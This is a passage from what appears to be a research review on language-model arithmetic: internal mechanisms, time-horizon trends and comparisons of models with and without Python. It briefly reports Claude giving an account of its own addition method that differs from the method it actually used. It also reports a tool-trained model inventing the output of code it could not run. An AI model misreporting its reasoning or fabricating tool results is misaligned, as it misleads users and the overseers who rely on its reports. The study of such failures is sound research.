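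Balter and colleagues found that training a model on one method of multiplication made it worse at multiplying. They trained versions of two Qwen models on about 1,000 worked examples each, using column multiplication, splitting a factor into parts, or rounding and correcting. They then compared each version with the original on 144 problems. For the smaller model, training turned 113 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected one. For the larger model, 117 correct answers became wrong and four wrong answers were corrected. Training on the format of worked examples, without any particular method, also made the models worse. The training data was artificial and limited, so these results are little evidence of what a developer could achieve with far more.

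### Thousand-digit sums in October 2026

The next set of scores is much more recent. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran current models on 220 problems. Some were additions of numbers between 10 and 1,000 digits long, the others multiplications of numbers with at most 20 digits, and there were 20 problems at each length. The models could reason in writing, at a high setting, within a budget of 32,768 tokens. Apart from the last column, the scores are out of 20:

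| Model | 100-digit sums | 300-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 20-digit products | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 168 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 152 |
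| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 149 |

Mohsenvand does not state outright that the models had no tools. But the caller normally has to switch on code execution, and a model with Python would be unlikely to get a 300-digit sum wrong.

In Mohsenvand's tests, the three leading models made no mistakes on products of two 20-digit numbers or on sums of up to 100 digits. The products have a load of about 1,440, four times the load at which Gemini 3.1 Pro started making mistakes in the April study. The sums were as long as any that Bie and colleagues had used when they concluded from older models that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem. The new results do not quite refute that conclusion, because Mohsenvand let the models reason at length and gave each only one attempt per problem, though the distinction hardly matters to anyone who just wants a right answer.

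Models still make errors, but now on longer numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol's sums contain about 5,500 borderline columns in total. If each of its three wrong answers began with one bad carry, it misjudged roughly one such column in 1,800. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, but the rate is far below the 1 per cent in the worked example.

The models also failed in different ways. Most of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually ran out of tokens before they reached an answer, which a user can see. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the token budget but gave wrong sums that looked just like right ones, with 1 to 637 incorrect digits.

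Testing cannot rule out such errors entirely. Mohsenvand proves that when each step of a calculation can read the steps before it, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests guarantees correct answers at every length. The proof constructs a model with a small disturbance that grows with the length of the text. For any finite set of tests, the disturbance can be weak enough that the model passes them all, yet strong enough to change an answer in some longer calculation. Real models need not contain such a disturbance. The theorem means only that a guarantee has to come from how the system works, as it does for an ordinary adding program.

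### More room, but no more steps

Multiplication and addition follow known procedures, but competition problems also require a model to work out what to calculate. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested how much of this models can do without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45 per cent of 907 fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer each one immediately. The score rose to 51 per cent when Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem as meaningless filler.

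Repeating the problem five times and adding 300 words of dummy Latin both had the same effect. None of this gives the model new information, so the extra tokens probably help by letting the network do more work in parallel before it answers, though not more steps in sequence. Baherwani and colleagues found a bigger gain on four-digit multiplication, where counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent. They caution that extra tokens also change the other tokens' positions and what the model attends to, so added computation may not be the only cause.

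Filler does not help every model. On a set of generated arithmetic problems in Greenblatt's study, it made no measurable difference to GPT-4o and cut Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2 to 31.8 per cent. Letting a model reason before it answers helps much more. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 90.6 per cent of the competition problems.

### Three minutes of human work

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) extended this work to 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5, and to 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and subjects related to safety. The researchers prevented the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

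A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is estimated by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on questions of different lengths. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Across the 14 models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 167 to 691 days.

The human times come from three sources. Some benchmarks already had records of how long people took, Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of real times. The trend stayed roughly the same when the researchers excluded Claude's estimates and kept only questions with measured human times.

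Ward and colleagues define human time as the time a person needs with a calculator, paper and pencil. Multiplying 4,817 by 6,392 takes a person with a calculator a few seconds, so a model that can do it without tools gets credit for only a few seconds of work. The three-minute figure therefore measures reasoning in general and could badly understate how much calculation a model can do.

Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to solve it in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could solve questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning, and the figure doubled every 437 days. The two measures show similar trends, so it is less likely that the first trend came from bad estimates of human time.

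Memorisation is a more serious worry. A model that has seen a question and its answer in training can repeat the answer at once, however long the question would take a person. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80 to 90 per cent of the problems in well-known competition sets without reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, as one would expect if it had memorised them. He therefore assembled a new set from more obscure sources.

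Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall and that their headline figure tracks reasoning imperfectly. They keep the questions private so that future models don't train on them. But the test may also understate what models can do, because models that normally reason in writing are forced to answer at once. The researchers therefore treat three minutes as a lower bound.

### The faster trend for agents

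The time-horizon method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) compared AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, with human experts who were timed on a collection of tasks. It found that the best agents' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizons of public models at 27 hours.

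METR's horizon of 27 hours is 540 times Ward and colleagues' three minutes, and its doubling time of 3.6 months is less than a third of their 373 days. Tools may not account for all of the difference, because METR's agents also write out their reasoning, often at great length. Ward and colleagues note that their trend diverges from METR's earlier one after GPT-4, and they attribute the divergence to the growth of written reasoning, without mentioning tools.

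The tasks also differ. METR's are mostly software tasks, in which an agent uses tools to read files, edit code and run tests. A model without tools would fail many of these however well it calculated, because it could not open the files. Ward and colleagues mostly used questions that a person can answer in minutes.

The 373-day doubling time covers the whole period since 2019, while the 3.6-month doubling time is a recent rate for agents, which improved more slowly before that. METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also uncertain. As of its January update (METR, 2026), it had measured these times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. METR also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

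A little evidence comes closer to isolating the effect of tools. Epoch AI, a research group, checked whether AI progress had recently sped up on several measures. It found a speed-up on three of them, mostly in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models no external tools. The lack of tools could explain the difference, but Epoch AI suggests another possible reason: recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on this kind of work. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

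## How trained models do arithmetic internally

When GPT-5.5 multiplies two four-digit numbers without writing any steps, it must do the calculation within its layers. It may have learned a general procedure, like the one children learn at school, which should also work on longer numbers, or a set of partial rules, which may fail outside the range of numbers it trained on. Test scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of trained networks, have looked for the answer, mostly in small and mid-sized models.

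### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. A network's neurons, which each output a single number, are hard to interpret because most serve many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million simpler units called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 9". The researchers then mapped which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

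Two paths run side by side:

- **Size.** A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. This activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

The last-digit path and the size path together give 95. The last-digit path works like a lookup table, because the model has memorised the sums of single digits, and it gives a final digit of 5. The size path gives an estimate of 92, and the closest number ending in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have led to the same answer, so the model doesn't need a separate carry step.

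This scheme can't fully explain how models add longer numbers. To add 4,817 and 6,392 the same way, the model would need an estimate of the sum accurate to within 5, which is almost the exact answer.

But the rules are more general than memorised answers. Lindsey and colleagues found the same 6-and-9 feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

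The researchers' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from those successes. The map describes the stand-in network rather than Claude itself, so they checked it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same two paths as before, so Claude had described a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

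The paper attributes the mismatch between the model's explanation of addition and its actual method to how it learned each skill. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced right answers, and nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method.

Better training may narrow the gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that some of these failures may come from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit. In one experiment in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the correlation between a model's descriptions of its decisions and its actual behaviour rose from 0.25 to 0.83 during training, although the training included no self-reports. But a model can give an accurate description without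 having any access to the mechanism. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer because it learned to do so in training. Similarly, a future Claude could describe the two paths correctly just because it had read about them.

A chain of thought is different, because the model can use it to reach the answer. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested this on Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. Dalton blocked the model from looking back at one statement in its working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements, so the model did use at least some of what it had written.

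### Rules of thumb and turning dials

The two paths in Claude resemble what *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had found in four open models, the largest a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces the output of one part of a network with the output that part gave on a different problem. If the model's answer changes, that part matters to the calculation.

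In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes answers in that range more likely. On a problem such as 226 − 68, many such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely. The researchers matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to such a rule.

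Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 per cent. Other rules still supported the right answer, which kept accuracy from falling further. When the model was wrong, enough rules applied, but they gave the right answer too little support. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between an algorithm and memorisation.

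Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to what sounds like the opposite conclusion, although two of their three models were the same. They found that the models store a number from 0 to 99 as a position on a line and on four dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On a dial with period T, the number a sits at an angle of 360° × a ÷ T, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles on each dial:

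| Dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Period 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The slowest dial would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error gives the wrong answer. On the period-10 dial they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. Claude has a similar split, with size and last digit handled separately.

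Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out most of the process in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. Units called attention heads bring the two numbers together, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build the dial positions of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn them into an answer. The researchers could not determine how the middle layers add the angles. They suspect the network uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

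The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers could be taking its input from the period-2 dial. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the important neurons with formulas based on the dials, GPT-J kept roughly three quarters of its performance with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism.

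The remaining dispute is partly over what to call an algorithm. The most useful test would be whether the method works on longer numbers. Neither study ran that test, because both used only numbers that the models read as single tokens. Even on these numbers, GPT-J got about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong.

### The missing carry

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found something that looks more like column addition, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. By intervening on one group, they could change the model's prediction for that digit. Any method for longer numbers also has to pass carries between columns, but in a review of this research, Dalton points out that nobody had found a mechanism in a general language model that changes a digit and also updates the carry correctly. Most of the studies had used only problems without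 carries.

Dalton looked for the carry in Olmo 3 with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a value from a network's internal state. The probes could detect carries, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the information they read. To test this, Dalton swapped parts of the internal state between pairs of problems with opposite carries, chosen so that exactly one digit of the answer should change. In the final version of the model, one method of swapping produced the expected answer in 8 of 64 pairs, and another never did. Either the model spreads the carry over many parts of its internal state, or Dalton swapped the wrong parts.

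The probes worked about equally well before and after reinforcement learning, but the written working improved. Earlier versions of Olmo 3 also gave better answers when Dalton supplied the final version's working. At least in this model, the later training seems to have improved written calculation more than calculation within the layers.

Transformers can carry correctly, however. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer only to add and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition algorithm directly into the weights of existing models, though it can carry across only a limited number of columns.

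### Why ordinary training failed at multiplication

Multiplication makes the carry problem harder. To get one digit of the product, a network needs the sum of several partial products and the carry from the previous column. In the hundreds column of 4,817 × 6,392, the partial products are 8 × 2, 1 × 9 and 7 × 3, which add up to 46. Adding the 6 carried from the tens column gives 52, so the digit is 2 and 5 carries to the thousands column.

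Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer network on 80,800 four-digit multiplications, with the digits in reverse order, units first. When the training data contained only problems and answers, the network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right but less than 1 per cent of whole products. A twelve-layer network did no better.

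The network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits in between, which depend on the most partial products. Training improves a network through small changes that each reduce its error. Here the network reached a partial solution that left out many of the digits it needed, and no small change reduced the error further.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer design on examples that at first included the partial products and running sums between the problem and the answer. With every pass through the data, they deleted eight more tokens of this working, until only the problem and answer were left. The resulting network solved 100 per cent of its test problems without writing any steps.

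Researchers partly reverse-engineered this network. In the first layer, each attention head looks at a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. When the network writes a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the products it needs from the positions that hold them. For the hundreds digit of 4,817 × 6,392, the product 8 × 2 would be stored at the 2 of 6,392, and 1 × 9 and 7 × 3 at its 3. The network keeps these intermediate results in its internal state, where a reader of the text cannot see them.

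To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues again trained a two-layer network without written working, but added a second objective. At every digit, two attention heads in the second layer also had to predict the running sum, which is 52 in the example. With this addition, the network reached 99 per cent accuracy.

### How far the fixes reach

The same two-layer architecture scored close to zero or close to perfect depending on how the researchers trained it, so the architecture was not the obstacle. This favours the view that advanced AI will calculate internally, because a model's failure at a calculation today may be weak evidence of what better training could achieve.

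The layout of the numbers can also greatly affect accuracy. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, October 2026) reported that putting a space between digits raised a six-layer network's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1 per cent to as much as 89 per cent. The researchers suggest that the space gives the network a free position to work out the next digit. They did find a usable carry in this network, stored as an angle on a ring. When they swapped this state between problems, one middle digit changed as predicted in up to 84 per cent of cases. They think general models rely on heuristics because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

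But each of these fixes was made for one task. Someone must supply the written steps before they can be gradually deleted, and must know that the network lacks running sums before training it on them. An ordinary program has to generate these steps and sums, so the developer already has a program that does the calculation. The approach may work beyond multiplication, since *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradual removal can also teach a transformer to compute parity, which is whether a list contains an odd number of 1s. Still, it would be laborious to teach a model everything a Python library can do this way.

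These networks also learned to multiply numbers of only one length. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, attributes this to using a transformer on digits written in a single line. Wei laid out all the partial products on a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to repeatedly update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of at most six binary digits, it made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Part of the multiplication was already done, because the grid contained every partial product before the network started. But small transformers given the same grid learned the single step perfectly and then failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. If this is true of large transformers too, better training may let a model multiply longer numbers internally without giving it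 a procedure that works at every length.

### What about much larger models?

Bai and colleagues write that scaling does not help, but their larger network had only twelve layers. They also cite an earlier model with two billion parameters that reached 95 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning on multiplication. Frontier models now do even better without written steps, so some combination of scale, data and training evidently makes this possible. The experiments on small networks cannot show which combination is responsible, or whether large models store partial products in the same way as small ones.

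Tracing a large model is much harder. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, explains that models beyond about 70 billion parameters have too many interacting parts to examine by hand, and that a single output may depend on many attention heads across many layers. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to interpret its method's results on a prompt of only tens of words. Size may not be the main difficulty. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared designs on three tasks and found that the type of attention was a better predictor of how widely a mechanism was spread than the number of parameters.

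A large model's mistakes can also hint at how it does arithmetic. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a formula that predicts how accuracy falls as a task gets longer, assuming the model uses the same method at every length. The formula worked for addition by a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model but failed completely for Gemini Pro. It worked for Gemini Pro too when the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit method in writing. Gemini Pro may therefore switch methods depending on the length of the numbers, although a pattern of errors is only indirect evidence of what happens inside the model.

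Qwen3.5-397B would be a good model to trace next because it rarely gets a four-digit product wrong and researchers can run it on their own machines. If they found carries in its internal state and could swap them with predictable results, that would be much better evidence of a general procedure than a high score.

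## Experiments that compare the same model with and without a tool

To find out whether a tool improves a model's calculations, researchers give the model the same problems with and without it, as Bie and colleagues did with Gemini 2.5 Pro on long sums. Tracing the carries inside Qwen3.5-397B would show how it multiplies, but not whether it would do better with an interpreter. A fair comparison is hard to set up because a tool usually comes with a different prompt and extra training. A model that runs code also needs fewer tokens to reach an answer, so any limit on tokens favours it. Each of these differences can change the score by itself.

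### 512 hard problems

After proving their theorems about tools, Lin and Xu ran an experiment on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems to train one version to reason with a Python interpreter and another to reason only in text.

Lin and Xu scored the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve the problem at all. Pass@256 matters more for their theory, which is about solutions that a text-only model would almost never produce.

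| Test | Attempts | With Python | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 1 | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 256 | 82.0% | 68.4% |

AIME is an American school competition, with 30 problems in each of these sets. Omni-MATH-512 contains the 512 hardest problems that a program can mark reliably from a larger olympiad collection. The version with Python solved about 79 of these (15.4 per cent) that the text-only model missed in all 256 attempts, and missed about nine (1.8 per cent) that the text-only model solved.

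The lead of the model with Python over the text-only model shrinks on every test as the number of attempts grows. With 256 attempts, the lead is two problems on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. So part of Python's benefit is greater reliability on problems that the text-only model could already solve sometimes.

Lin and Xu label the text-only model "Qwen3 8B", so it may be the original model and not the version they retrained. If so, some of the tool-using model's lead on single attempts comes from training. Training is less likely to explain its lead at 256 attempts, because earlier work they cite found that original models tend to overtake retrained ones when both get many attempts.

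The token limit is a bigger worry, because every answer had to fit into 16,384 tokens and written reasoning about hard problems often runs longer. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller Qwen3 model with a limit of 80,000 tokens. The model hardly ever used its tool, and its answers to a different set of hard problems averaged 15,300 tokens. With a higher limit, Lin and Xu's text-only model might have solved some of the 79 problems it missed.

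### What the model used Python for

Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only when a problem is mostly computation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each of the 512 problems from 1, for abstract problems that no program can solve, to 5, for problems that a textbook algorithm solves directly. Python helped most on problems with high ratings, but even on those rated 2.5 or lower, the version with Python led by about 9 points at 256 attempts.

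Reading the model's answers, Lin and Xu found three ways in which it used code.

**Turning an insight into a search.** One problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, whose corners all lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model worked out in text that the answer depends on whether this equation has a suitable solution for x between 0 and 1:

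m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then wrote a program that checked all 10,000 pairs and counted 940, which is correct.

The model used code to explore a problem about the roots of cubic equations. It guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, used short snippets of code to compute the roots in several other cases, and then went back to algebra to argue for its guess.

**Calculating.** In a geometry problem, the model planned the solution in text and left a long series of coordinate calculations to Python.

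Only the last of these uses Python as a calculator. Cheng and colleagues used another model to sort the problems that their own 30-billion-parameter model had solved into similar categories, and they also found that code was used more often to explore than to do precise arithmetic. This matters for the absorption forecast because a model with perfect internal arithmetic would no longer need Python for the coordinates, but it would still need a way to work through 10,000 pairs.

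The polygon problem also shows that Python guarantees the arithmetic but does not check the model's choice of test. For each pair, the program looked for a change of sign between two values of x. A change of sign proves that there is a solution, but a curve can cross zero twice and end with the sign it started with, and the program would have missed those solutions. This happens not to occur in this problem.

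In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) tested their seven-billion-parameter model on AIME problems. (They are a different team from the Bai and colleagues who trained networks to multiply.) In 36 per cent of the model's 615 wrong answers, all the code had run without an error. The researchers attribute these failures to flawed code, but the mistake could equally have been in the surrounding text.

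Cheng and colleagues describe a model that worked through a counting problem in text and got 2,420 ÷ 32 = 75.625, which cannot be a count. The model then wrote a program based on the same wrong assumptions. The program rounded the result down to 75, and the model gave that as its answer instead of the correct 88.

The benefit of code also varies by branch of mathematics. Bai, Min and colleagues found large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics but hardly any in geometry, where the difficulty often lies in finding the right construction. This is compatible with Lin and Xu's 9-point result, because an abstract problem can still have small cases worth trying.

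### Calling code earlier

After training, Lin and Xu's model typically reasoned for about 4,000 tokens before it first called Python. They suspected that earlier calls would help it explore, so they tried rewarding the model for calling Python sooner.

Lin and Xu first added a bonus for calling Python early to each answer's score, and training collapsed. The training method generates eight answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all eight are correct, their scores differ only by the bonus, so about half of them count as failures because they called Python later than the others. Lin and Xu solved this by adding the bonus after the comparison with the average and capping it, so that a correct answer always kept some of its credit.

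The model now made its first Python call after about 1,000 tokens and averaged 3.3 calls per problem, up from 1.3. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change, although it had plenty of room to improve. On these problems, most of Python's benefit seems to have come from the few calls the model was already making.

That may not hold for every model. Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model, each on the work of a different teacher. One teacher made many short calls to Python, each building on earlier results, and the other wrote a few long programs. The copy that learned from the first teacher averaged 29 calls per problem, compared with 1.2 for the other, and was more accurate. But the teachers also differed in other ways, so the number of calls may not explain the difference in accuracy.

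### When training builds in the tool

Training a model to use a tool can make it worse without one. Bai, Min and colleagues tested their model with and without a Python interpreter, both before and after reinforcement learning with Python. Code helped in both cases, but the trained model did much worse when they took the interpreter away. Part of the gap between such a model's performance with and without the tool comes from learned reliance on it, so the gap overstates how much the problems require a tool.

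Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model only on examples that used Python. Its score without tools on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fell from 54.3 to 34.1 per cent. The model kept writing programs it could not run, made up their output and reasoned from it, and 44 per cent of its answers hit the token limit. Mixing text-only examples into the training data raised the score to 49.0 per cent.

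A model without such training has the opposite problem. When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to the original model, its score fell from 54.3 to 50.3 per cent, and a larger model with 30 billion parameters fell from 66.0 to 58.0 per cent. Neither model called Python more than a handful of times, so the change of prompt must have caused most of the drop. The lower scores are therefore not good evidence that using Python makes models worse at mathematics.

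The cleanest comparison comes from the end of the same study. Cheng and colleagues combined mixed examples with reinforcement learning to produce two models, TRICE-4B and TRICE-30B. Without tools, these do about as well as the original models or better on nearly every test, so the training has not visibly handicapped them. The researchers then tested each model with and without Python, asking every question eight times and allowing up to 80,000 tokens:

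| Test | TRICE-4B, no tool | TRICE-4B, Python | TRICE-30B, no tool | TRICE-30B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 96.7% | 89.2% | 99.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | 71.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 92.5% |
| BeyondAIME | 58.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 82.5% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 61.0% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| APEX 2025 | 5.6% | 13.9% | 0.0% | 16.7% |

Python adds between 8 and 18 points in every case. The improvement over the original models is larger because it includes gains from training. On BeyondAIME, for instance, the smaller model gained 17 points, about 4 from training and about 13 from the tool.

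### Putting numbers in order

A much wider gap appears in Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They gave twelve models a row of 8, 12 or 16 numbers and asked for a series of swaps between neighbours that would turn one order into another. The row 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, for example, takes three swaps to sort:

1. Swap 3 and 1 to get 1, 3, 4, 2, 5.
2. Swap 4 and 2 to get 1, 3, 2, 4, 5.
3. Swap 3 and 2 to get 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

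This is a state-tracking task like the one with the cups. The models had to write down every swap and the row it produced. In the tool condition they could call an exact solver. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved between 17 and 42 per cent by written reasoning and between 76 and 94 per cent with the solver. GPT-4o's results show how the gap opens:

| Swaps needed | Written reasoning | With the solver |
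|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

Guo and colleagues describe this decline with an error rate that grows along the way. For GPT-4o, the chance of a mistake at step i is 0.02 + 0.001 × i, which is 3 per cent at step 10 and 5 per cent at step 30. Adding these up over d steps gives approximately 0.02d + 0.0005d², and the chance of making no mistake at all is at most

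e^−(0.02d + 0.0005d²)

- For 10 swaps, the exponent is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which gives 78 per cent.
- For 22 swaps, it is 0.44 + 0.24 = 0.68, which gives about 50 per cent.
- For 30 swaps, it is 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, which gives 35 per cent.

In the tests, GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of the puzzles at 10 swaps and 34 per cent at 30. The formula's close match to these results doesn't independently confirm it, because the researchers chose its two error figures to fit them. They call the point where accuracy falls to 50 per cent the deterministic horizon. It ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for OpenAI's o3-mini. By the same formula, GPT-4o would stay at least 95 per cent accurate for only about two swaps.

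A growing error rate fits GPT-4o's results clearly better than a constant one. Part of the growth could arise because puzzles that need more swaps also tend to have longer rows. Guo and colleagues therefore point to other tasks, such as following a simple machine that switches between a fixed number of states, where GPT-4o's horizon was 21 steps.

The paper attributes the growth in errors to the model spreading its attention more thinly as the text gets longer. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more thinly spread. But both change as a puzzle gets longer, so this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. The paper estimates that the measured spread would account for only about 11 per cent of the growth in errors.

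### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues go further and argue, on weak evidence, that the limit comes from the architecture, so training cannot remove it. If they are right, models will have to delegate long exact calculations to tools however good they become.

The evidence comes mainly from one fine-tuning experiment, in which Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 5,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 86.5 to 92.7 per cent on puzzles of up to ten swaps, but only from 18.4 to 19.3 per cent on those of more than 20. One modest round of training therefore did little to help one small model on the longer puzzles. The two-layer networks that learned to multiply only after a change in training would have looked just as limited after a single failed attempt. Guo and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would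 take larger models and more data.

Theory gives no reason to expect a ceiling at around 30 steps either. The model writes out the whole row after each swap, so the next step requires only the latest row and the target. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction can repeat this for as many steps as the model is allowed to write. Guo and colleagues estimate, from rough guesses about GPT-4o's design, that a layer's attention can pass on about 18,000 bits, while a row of 16 numbers takes about 44. They accept that total capacity does not limit the models and instead propose a gradual loss of precision, which they have not derived from the architecture.

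The paper also reports that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's width, the length of the lists of numbers it passes between layers. The fit uses only four models, and Guo and colleagues note that a formula based on the number of parameters fits them at least as well. The horizons in this fit are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. The paper estimates that Llama-3.3-70B stays above 50 per cent until 28 swaps, and GPT-4o only until 22. Yet on puzzles of more than 20 swaps, Llama scored 24.6 per cent and GPT-4o 28.3 per cent. Llama's two figures can both be right only if its accuracy collapses just after 28 swaps, but the formula describes a smooth decline.

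Newer results are also evidence against a fixed limit. The most recent model in the study is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, got nearly all of Mohsenvand's thousand-digit sums right by written reasoning. Addition is an easier kind of state tracking, because each column passes on only a carry rather than a whole row of numbers. But Guo and colleagues also tested arithmetic with carries, where GPT-4o's horizon was 24 steps. The limit GPT-4o reached there evidently does not apply to every language model.

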